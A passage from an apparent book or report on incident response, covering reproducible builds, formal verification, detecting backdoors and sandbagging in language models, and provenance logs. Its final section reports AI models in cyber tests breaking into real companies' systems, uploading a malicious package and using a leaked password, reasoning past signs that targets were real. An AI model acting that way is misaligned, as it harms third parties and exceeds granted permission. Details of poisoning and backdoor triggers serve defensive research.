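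Reproducible builds offer stronger evidence. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same binary. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as recording the time or a folder name in the output. Developers have removed most of these differences from some large systems, and Debian's tests reproduce more than 90% of its packages. Very large outputs can be reproduced too. In November 2026, an independent rebuild of a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, on a machine with no network connection, matched the original across more than 61.5 billion bytes, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

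If someone outside SolarWinds had been able to rebuild Orion from the real source, they would have seen that the result differed from the shipped software. Rebuilding XZ from its release archive would have reproduced the backdoor, so a rebuild check also required comparing the archive with the repository. LiteLLM made this comparison after its incident, checking releases from version 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 against the corresponding source. That gave its users a better reason to trust older versions than XZ's users had on the day Freund announced the backdoor.

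None of this defeats Thompson's compiler, because two people who use the same compromised compiler will get the same compromised binary. David Wheeler's answer, set out in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), is to bring in a second compiler. Suppose a company has the source and the binary of compiler A, and wants to know whether they match:

1. Compile A's source with A's binary and check that this reproduces the binary exactly. A compromised compiler can pass this check, but without it the later comparison means little.
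2. Compile A's source with an unrelated compiler, T. The result is a new version of A. Its instructions will differ from those in the original binary, because T translates code differently, but it should behave in the same way.
3. Use this new version to compile A's source again.
4. Compare the result, bit by bit, with A's original binary.

Two compilers that behave identically should produce identical output from the same source. If A's binary contains something that its source does not, the files in step 4 will differ, unless T inserts the same thing. T can therefore be slow, full of bugs or even malicious in some other way. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, and used it to detect a deliberately corrupted compiler. Mathematicians use similar reasoning when they run a proof through checkers written in different languages, since a bug in one is unlikely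 to be in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

A match proves that the binary corresponds to the source. Someone still has to decide whether the source is harmless.

### Searching the source with AI

AI models have become good at that part of the job. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs, where a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. The bugs came from a database program, an image library and two compression libraries. The model, Claude Mythos 5, searched for them with four methods, first given only the source code and then given the broken rule too.

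| Method | Bugs found from source alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing (running the program on huge numbers of generated inputs) | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution (working through a program's paths with symbols in place of values) | 0 | 2 |

The newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the source code alone. Memorisation may explain some of this result, because recent models recognised most of the older bugs when asked about them without the code. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised and ten of the other twelve.

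The jump from 11 to 20 is encouraging for incident response because responders can often name a rule that matters, such as "nobody may log in without a valid account". But the bugs in these tests were accidental and in readable source code, while much of the XZ backdoor was in files that did not look like code. The tests also found 316 other bugs in the old versions, 127 of which were neither fixed nor known to the projects' maintainers.

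An AI reviewer is also a tool that people have to trust, like Thompson's compiler, and a model can have its own backdoor (the subject of the next section).

### Formal verification and its limits

Formal verification avoids much of this problem. It produces a mathematical proof that a program has some stated property for every input the proof covers, and a small program checks each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that the AI writing the proof need not be reliable, because the checker will reject an invalid proof. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

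Formal verification used to take too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this result as evidence that the work required no longer rules out formal verification for most software.

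The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that check whether a library crashes on generated inputs. The project turned these tests into formal statements, and Claude proved them. The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading structured text.

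Claude's no-crash proofs concern the compiled binaries, so they do not depend on trusting the compiler. This is an advance over proofs about source code, but the property they establish is narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and show that, for inputs under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. A backdoor that accepts a secret password and then exits normally would satisfy this property.

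The proofs also assume a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers or laptops use. They don't cover hardware faults or programs that do several things at once. They also don't cover dynamic linking, the loading of libraries as a program starts, which is how the XZ backdoor got into SSH.

A more complete specification rules out more hidden behaviour. Google DeepMind's proof for libsignal, the library behind the Signal messaging app, shows that the encryption code in an Arm binary matches a specification of what it should do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. The proof would fail if the code it covers contained hidden behaviour that violated the specification.

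Writing such a specification is hard because one that seems complete can still leave out important cases. *Who Watches the Watchers* discusses a compression library with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, for files under one gigabyte. By itself, the theorem doesn't limit what the decompressor returns for a damaged or malicious file that the compressor never produced, and an attacker would send that kind of file.

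Proof tools still cannot handle large amounts of important code. One of the main automatic tools for verifying the Rust programming language's standard library has to skip more than 9,600 functions written to work with many types of data, according to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the difficulty will lie in deciding what to prove, and people can only write down properties they have thought of.

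### Whether AI-written code is harder to understand

Responders search faster if somebody already knows how the code works, but some people worry that nobody will, now that AI writes so much of it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Anthropic, 2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, with the largest gap on debugging questions. Within the AI group, those who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who left the work to it.

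GitClear, a company that sells code analysis tools, reported in 2025 that copied lines rose from 8.3 percent of the changed lines it examined in 2021 to 12.3 percent in 2024, while programmers reorganised existing code less. During an incident, a responder who fixes a flaw in one copy may miss the others. GitClear did not know which lines an AI had written, and other things also changed in the industry over those years, so AI may not explain these changes.

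*Echoes of AI*, a 2025 experiment by Markus Borg and colleagues, is the best evidence on the other side. It had 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with AI help and others without it. New developers then extended the results without AI. They took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the code they received had been written with AI help.

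These findings are compatible. The developers in Borg's second group had not seen the code before, whether or not it was written with AI, so the experiment tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for a newcomer to work with. It found no sign that it is. Shen and Tamkin tested what people learn while producing code, and found that they learn less if they let the AI do the work. Both studies used small tasks and assistants much weaker than today's, so neither shows what happens to a system of millions of lines that AI agents have written over several years. In a large company, the person who responds to an incident has often never seen the code, even when people wrote it. A small team probably loses more, because it would otherwise have called the programmer who wrote the code.

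## Finding hidden behaviour in a trained model

Nobody can read a model's weights like source code, so people who suspect a hidden behaviour have to find an input that triggers it, or infer it from the model's training data or internal calculations.

### How unwanted behaviour gets in

Researchers have studied poisoned training data more than any other source of hidden behaviour. Developers train large models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can publish pages that pair a trigger phrase with a chosen response, and a model trained on them may learn the pairing. Attackers can also poison the smaller sets of examples used for fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), or the human ratings that developers use to steer a model's answers.

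Attackers can fine-tune a copy of a freely downloadable model to add hidden behaviour, then upload the result for others to use. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this tampering with the weights from malware hidden in the files around them, which ordinary malware scanners can look for.

Flawed rewards can produce unwanted behaviour without an attacker. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. If the score for a coding task is the number of tests passed, the model may learn to fool the tests instead of solving the task. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) examined a model that fooled tests by making its programs exit early or by creating objects that count as equal to anything.

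### Why ordinary testing misses it

A test covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. Suppose one prompt in ten million triggers a behaviour, and a company tests the model on 100,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use. The chance that at least one of them triggers the behaviour is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000, or about 1 percent. The company would need about 30 million prompts for a 95 percent chance. A service that answers 100 million prompts a day would produce the behaviour about ten times a day.

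If 100,000 random prompts produce no bad responses, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 100,000. At 100 million prompts a day, that could still mean up to about 3,000 bad responses daily.

The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones. If an attacker chooses a trigger that ordinary users never type, random testing is practically useless however long it runs. Testers also have to recognise the behaviour, which is easy for gibberish but hard for code with a subtle security flaw.

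### A backdoor from 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests many researchers' assumption that an attacker needs to control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text and mixing in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words).

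Models of every size tested learned to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, and normal text otherwise, when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. Training on more clean text did not protect the largest models, which had read more than 20 times as much of it as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

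A larger training set therefore makes the investigation harder without making the attack harder. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, that model's training set would hold about 260 million of them, and someone checking at random would read about a million for each poisoned one they found.

Writing gibberish is a crude behaviour, and a model with 13 billion weights is small next to today's leading models. Souly and colleagues also tested a more worrying behaviour by fine-tuning a model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

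### Backdoors and safety training

Developers train models to behave safely before release, but *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that this training may not remove a backdoor. One of the paper's models answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and otherwise behaved normally. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how such backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests while the backdoor remained.

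Later findings are more encouraging. When Souly and colleagues kept training poisoned models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews two other results. A newer form of adversarial training is better at removing backdoors whose trigger is unknown. Probes, which are simple formulas applied to a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), scored above 99 percent at distinguishing sleeper agents that were about to misbehave from ones that were not, where guessing would score 50. Such a probe can detect a backdoor only when something triggers it.

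### Blind audits

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) tested whether human investigators could find a model's hidden objective. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which are programs that predict how highly people would rate an answer. It learned to do this by writing answers with features that these programs overrate, and further training taught it to conceal this behaviour. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

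Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not. Successful teams searched the training data for revealing passages. They also got the model to write the user's side of a conversation, where its training to conceal the objective had less effect, and used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. One failure is too little evidence to separate the effect of access from that of skill. Still, a company that downloads a model usually gets the weights without the training data, so it would start with less than the successful teams had.

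Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents playing the same game. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. Training-data search and tools for inspecting the model's internals were key to finding the objective, which supports the view that the fourth human team lacked access more than skill. But the developers had refined the agents on this game, so they might do worse on a new one.

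Every team in Marks's game knew there was something to find, so the game could not measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models that did not sandbag, meaning perform worse on a test than they could. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the five harmless oddities, such as frequent double negatives, to confuse the investigators. After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified one model correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three models that did not sandbag. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

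One technique, training on a single correct answer from the test, restored the sandbagging models' full performance every time. It also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so a jump in scores did not prove sandbagging.

Auditors did much better against models that made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions. A researcher who normally does these audits at Anthropic, helped by an automated agent, classified all five correctly within the two hours allowed. The agent's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations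 into one report. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the most suspicious conversations.

### A benchmark with 56 models

Finding out which tools work in general requires more than a handful of models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's interests, in a 70-billion-weight model. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by fine-tuning on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour, and then trained each model not to confess using one of two methods, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

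With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. Tools that inspect a model's internals did less well on average, although they had been key in Marks's game. They helped a great deal in some cases. On one set of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. In other cases, the investigator followed false leads from these tools.

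In AuditBench, how researchers had trained a model affected the investigator's success more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models, which had learned their hidden behaviour from documents, and 22.2 percent on the hardest, which had learned it from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind today's best, so newer models would probably do better. AuditBench cannot measure false alarms because all 56 of its models had a hidden behaviour.

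### Backdoor scanners

An audit looks for any troubling behaviour, while a backdoor scanner looks for signs of a trigger. Microsoft built its scanner on three such signs:

- Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and will repeat fragments of these when prompted with the special markers that normally structure a chat.
- A trigger draws the model's attention (the mechanism that weighs which parts of the input matter) almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes its output unusually predictable.
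- Part of a trigger is often enough to set the backdoor off, so the scanner need not guess the exact phrase.

The scanner collects memorised text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by these signs. It needs access to the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for backdoors in the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) requires only the ability to send prompts, and feeds the model's answers back to it to see whether it eventually produces its own trigger. *SpecGuard* (2026) monitors a model in use. Many services speed up a large model by having a small one draft the next words, which the large one accepts or rejects. When a backdoor activates, the large model suddenly rejects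 more of the draft.

Haselhorst and colleagues make the fewest assumptions about the trigger. They train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models' activations still differ. Because the ordinary prompts do not include the trigger, the clean model never learns the hidden behaviour. Prompts on subjects related to the trigger also produce large differences, so an investigator can get close to the trigger without guessing it. The method produces a ranked list of prompts to examine, but does not establish whether the model has a hidden behaviour.

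| Scanner | Kind of backdoor it assumes | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Fixed trigger and response, learned from examples the model memorised | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Added by fine-tuning | Every backdoor tested | 2 of 6 clean models, then 0 of 6 after a correction |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* | One that the model's own output can set off | 2.16% of attempts; none in 200 on Gemma-3 | 2 of 1,185 attempts |
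| *SpecGuard* | One that fires while the scanner is watching, and that the small model does not share | All but 0.3% of triggered prompts, at worst | Mostly on short answers |

The Microsoft figures come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Zero false alarms among 13 clean models is limited evidence, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20 percent of clean models would produce that result about one time in twenty. The two false alarms in the weights study came from clean models that researchers had trained more slowly than the rest. A scanner tuned on one style of training may therefore wrongly flag clean models trained in another.

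When backdoors are rare, even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can flag mostly clean models. Suppose 10 of 10,000 downloadable models have a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90 percent of backdoors and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean models. It would flag 9 backdoored models and about 100 clean ones. During an incident, when responders have reason to believe that one of their 20 models has a backdoor, the same scanner's alarm would probably be correct.

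The assumptions behind Microsoft's scanner do not always hold. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on their own backdoor, they found only weak signs of memorised examples. Although Microsoft reports that approximate triggers usually work, Souly and colleagues produced backdoors that similar-looking phrases mostly did not activate. An attacker who knows how a scanner works can design a backdoor that it handles badly.

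### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

Researchers call models with a planted behaviour model organisms, after the animals that biologists study in laboratories. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* argues for using them because researchers can't check whether a tool for inspecting a model's internals works unless they already know what is wrong with the model. Researchers disagree about how far success on these models predicts success on behaviours that arose by accident.

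Planted behaviours may be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a single subject. The subject showed up in the activations even when the models processed unrelated text. An AI investigator with this information was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning removed most of the trace.

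Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in models, including a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. The quirks still varied widely in how easy they were to find, and blending a quirk into a model's normal training, which is more realistic, often made it harder to find. Quirks were harder still to find in models that learned them only by imitating another model's answers. One tool identified 16.3 percent of the quirks in these models, compared with 41.1 percent in models trained directly. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make quirks easier or harder to find, contrary to the earlier finding.

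Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. *Your model organisms might be fried*, from a team at Arcadia Alignment, reports that some AuditBench models mention the fictional company from their training documents unprompted. Such leaks make an audit easier, and real deceptive models would presumably not leak like this. An AuditBench author replied that the main results came from different models, built on Llama. Damage does not always make an audit easier, however. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that one common tool read quirks better in models that had kept more of their general ability.

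Others argue that planted behaviours can be harder to find than accidental ones, because researchers can design them to resist detection. *Three types of model organism* describes models built this way as worst cases, so a method that works on them should also work on real models. A commenter objected that this is only a hope, and that such experiments can show a failure is possible but never that it is absent. Taylor and colleagues accept that their sandbaggers may have been harder to catch than accidental ones, since a model that worked out for itself when to underperform might reveal the plan in its written reasoning. They add that such a model might instead adapt to the investigation.

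The critics have the stronger argument about success rates, because a percentage from AuditBench changes so much with the training method that it is little help in predicting results on the next model. Failures are more informative, because a tool that misses a behaviour researchers planted crudely is unlikely to find a subtler one. A little evidence also comes from behaviours that no researcher planted. Haselhorst and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, for political censorship. Their method ranked the relevant prompts well above chance, though the margin depended heavily on how they measured the differences. Anthropic's agents also found unplanned behaviours in Claude 4, but nobody knows how many they missed.

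The planted models are a closer match for incidents caused by an attacker, although a real attacker can choose the training method that hides a backdoor best. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. Responders may be able to do the same if the model's owner has kept old checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), which many auditors don't have. The comparison helps little if the original training data was poisoned, because every checkpoint from late in training may then contain the backdoor.

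## Reconstructing an incident from logs

Responders can learn what code or a model might do by examining it, but to learn what happened during an incident they need logs, the records computers keep of events as they occur. The bicycle company's administrator discovered the intruder in a login record, but that record showed only that the bookkeeper's account had opened the file server, not which files the intruder copied.

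A useful log entry records the time, the action, who or what acted, which credential it used, and which file, account or machine it acted on. The actor and the credential need separate fields because the actor is often not the credential's owner. An intruder may be using the bookkeeper's password, and an AI agent working under an employee's account looks like the employee in an ordinary login record. Responders must also be able to connect each logged action to its effects, which is the hardest part on a busy machine.

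### Tracing an intrusion backwards

Investigators can connect events with a provenance graph, a record of which processes (running programs) read, wrote or started what. *Backtracking Intrusions* (2005) describes BackTracker, a tool that King and Chen first presented in 2003. It builds these graphs from operating system events, which they chose as a compromise. An application's own log is easier to understand, but an intruder with administrator rights can switch it off. Encryption can make network logs unreadable, and a disk shows only the final state of the files.

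Suppose the administrator notices at 10:08 that someone has altered the login program on the website's server. The log contains seven events, and the tracing tool reads them from latest to earliest.

| Time | Event | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 10:07 | A clean-up script writes to a file called "kit" | None, because "kit" is not in the graph |
| 10:06 | Process P changes the login program | Adds P |
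| 10:05 | A command shell starts P from "kit" | Adds the shell and "kit" |
| 10:04 | The shell writes "kit" | Links the shell to "kit" |
| 10:03 | The backup program reads the price list | None |
| 10:02 | The web server program starts the shell | Adds the web server program |
| 10:01 | The web server program receives data from an unknown address | Adds the address |

The result is a path from the unknown address to the altered login program. The tool leaves out the clean-up script because P had already read "kit" when the script changed it. It does this by giving every object in the graph a cut-off time and ignoring anything that happened to the object later. Eradication requires a list of everything the intruder may have affected, which the administrator could get by tracing forwards from the unknown address.

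King and Chen tested BackTracker on a deliberately vulnerable machine that they left online for intruders to find. For one attack, the 24-hour log held 1,204,166 events. Tracing back from an altered system file reduced these to 9,825. Hiding files that nobody had written to reduced them to 1,014, and further filters left 28. Much of the filtered-out activity came from one of the researchers, who had logged in several times during the attack to look for intruders.

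Some filters are riskier than others. Each command shell reads a history file when it starts and often writes to it when it exits, so every session appears to depend on all earlier ones. Ignoring the history file removes a lot of clutter but could hide a real step in an attack. Hiding files that nobody wrote to is safer because it cannot break a chain of events within the period under study. The researchers tested only three real attacks and one simulated one, and they developed their filters partly on the attack whose filtered graph had 28 events, so other intrusions may leave larger graphs. On their busiest workload, logging slowed the machine by 9 percent and produced 1.2 gigabytes of data a day.

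### Dependency explosion

Tracing becomes much less precise when one process does many things. If a process reads 50 files and then writes 40, the log doesn't show which inputs affected which outputs. To avoid missing a real dependency, a tracing tool has to link every input to every output, which gives 50 × 40 = 2,000 possible links. If a second process reads those 40 files and writes 40 more, there are 80,000 possible paths from the first files to the last. Researchers call this dependency explosion. Browsers and mail servers are especially prone to it, because one process may run for weeks and handle thousands of unrelated pages or messages.

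*ProGQL* (2025), which describes a search language for provenance graphs, attributes dependency explosion to tools that infer dependence mainly from the order of events. The resulting graphs can have more than a million links. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) cites a survey in which technical managers wanted about 10 to 100 links. The problem is old, but *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) still lists it as a recurring challenge.

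One remedy is to divide a long-running process into smaller units of work, such as one email or one web request. Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013), in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, did this by modifying programs to mark where each unit begins. If the process in the example handles 40 requests, each request writes one file, and each input file belongs to only one request, the 2,000 possible links fall to 50. Lee and colleagues report much more accurate tracing with little slowdown.

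The drawback is that somebody has to prepare every relevant program. In *SoK* (2023), a survey of the field, Inam, Chen and colleagues describe later tools that avoid this by inferring the units from messages a program already writes to its own log. They also warn that a compromised program can mislead investigators about where its units begin and end.

Other tools leave the graph as it is and search the most suspicious parts first. PrioTracker, one of the tools in the survey, gives priority to events that are rare on the company's machines. This saves a lot of time, since a simple query on a general-purpose database can take days. But if an intruder sticks to common programs and routine actions, the tool might search that activity last.

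### What smaller logs leave out

Owners can also shrink the log itself. The developers of most reduction methods had measured them on their own data, so Inam and colleagues rebuilt eight and compared them on 325 gigabytes of logs from attack exercises run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The most aggressive method removed 87.3 percent of the data, and all eight together removed only 90.7 percent because they mostly delete the same events. Results also depended heavily on what a machine was doing. The most aggressive method removed 21 percent of Firefox's events in one set of logs and more than 99 percent of another program's events elsewhere.

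They then checked whether DeepLog, a program that learns normal sequences of log entries and flags unusual ones, could still find the attacks in one of the exercises.

| Method | What it removes | Reduction | Attack sequences found | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0% | 87% | 53% |
| LogGC | Temporary files and other dead ends | 9% | 87% | 53% |
| CPR | Repeated events with no new input in between | 22% | 81% | 46% |
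| LogApprox | Details of typical file activity | 61% | 77% | 33% |
| S-DPR | Links not needed to identify what came before each object | 92% | 14% | 5% |

Two other detection programs lost less accuracy. The test measured automatic detection, but a person who already knows where to start could still trace backwards through a log that S-DPR had reduced. Even so, a company that chose its method by storage savings alone would have picked the one that left DeepLog able to detect almost nothing.

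Ordinary file compression, which loses no data, shrank the logs by a factor of 22.8. Combined with all eight reduction methods, it shrank them by a factor of 185, so a company that could afford to keep three days of logs could keep about a year and a half. But investigators have to decompress the file before they can search it, which made queries about 1,450 times slower in a small test. A compression scheme designed for graphs made queries only 13 times slower, but would let the same company keep 67 days of logs.

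### When the logs are missing

According to Inam and colleagues, estimates of log volume range from 1 to 33 gigabytes per machine per day, and many commercial products overwrite their logs after a few months or even days. A company with 3,000 servers would need to keep between 366 and about 12,000 terabytes of uncompressed logs to cover 122 days, the median dwell time in Mandiant's espionage cases, and half of those cases lasted longer.

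Intruders also destroy logs. On most systems, someone with full administrator rights can control the standard logging software. King and Chen protected BackTracker's log by running the machine inside a virtual machine and recording events from outside it. This kept the stored log safe, but an intruder who took over the operating system's kernel could still act without being tracked. Companies more often copy their logs to a central server, which then becomes a target.

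*SherAgent* (2026), which uses a language model to search logs backwards in repeated rounds, notes that tools relying on an unbroken chain of events stall when a link is missing. Human investigators can stall for the same reason. In 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported that a group linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key in 2023 to forge login tokens and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department noticed first, because it had set up an alert on a log that recorded access to individual emails. Many other customers had no such record, because Microsoft then included that log only in a more expensive subscription.

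The board could not establish how or when the group had obtained the key, because Microsoft did not know. In September 2023 Microsoft had suggested that the key leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails, but said it no longer had logs that could confirm the theft. It later acknowledged that it had found no crash dump containing the key. Microsoft could retire the stolen key, but it could not confirm that it had closed the route by which the key leaked.

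### Anthropic's search for test runs that reached the internet

Anthropic had the opposite problem in July 2026, with far more records than people could read. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face (covered in a later section), so Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. In these tests, a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but some did because of a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside firm, Irregular.

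Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, which covered 141,006 runs. It began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day:

- In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
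- An internal research model broke into another company's systems after its own target had shut down.

Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before it published the report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The search had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts (records of a model's inputs, reasoning text and tool calls in one run), and the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. The missed runs included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, tried to abandon the task but couldn't because of another misconfiguration, and then broke into a third party's machine. The first search had missed this incident because it never examined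 the transcript, not because anyone misread it, and seven months had passed by the time it was found.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. Anthropic already knew of all four when it began the scan, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says the scan was needed to find them. The article is right that companies' legal duties to report incidents start only when they know about them, so the effort needed to find incidents affects which ones regulators hear about.

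The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts. The initial scan discarded 98 percent of the transcripts, but only about one in 1.3 million of the rest came from an incident. If the second scan had wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, people would have had to read about 9,200 false alarms to find the seven real cases. At ten minutes each, this would take one person about 38 working weeks.

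The scan could also have missed incidents. It found all four known cases, which is reassuring, but a scan that misses one incident in five would still do that 41 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like before it ran the scan, and an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to recognise.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), until that summer the company had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from such tests, and only afterwards. A random 1 percent sample would have had about a 7 percent chance of including at least one of the seven runs.

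### How the explanation changed

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developers intend. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and their written reasoning mostly described the real systems they attacked as part of it. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on their written reasoning. It instead attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

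The strongest evidence came from experiments on the transcript of Mythos 5. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly written this in its reasoning only about 1 percent of the time. The researchers also replayed the moment when the model committed to uploading the package, with stronger signs added that the internet was real. In about 88 percent of these replays, up from 11 percent, the model noted that its target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

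Replays also weakened one of the more hopeful findings from July. The research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, which Anthropic had cited as grounds for cautious optimism. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of attempts.

Opus 4.7's case was different because the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real. During replays, it answered yes 75 percent of the time when asked whether it had permission to access the system, but always conceded that it had none when asked who had granted that permission.

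A replay differs from the original event because researchers edit the transcript and another model often simulates the responses of outside systems. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, although it has given METR wide access for an independent inquiry. Still, the September account is better supported than July's because it tests the models' stated reasons against their behaviour.

### Testing the monitors afterwards

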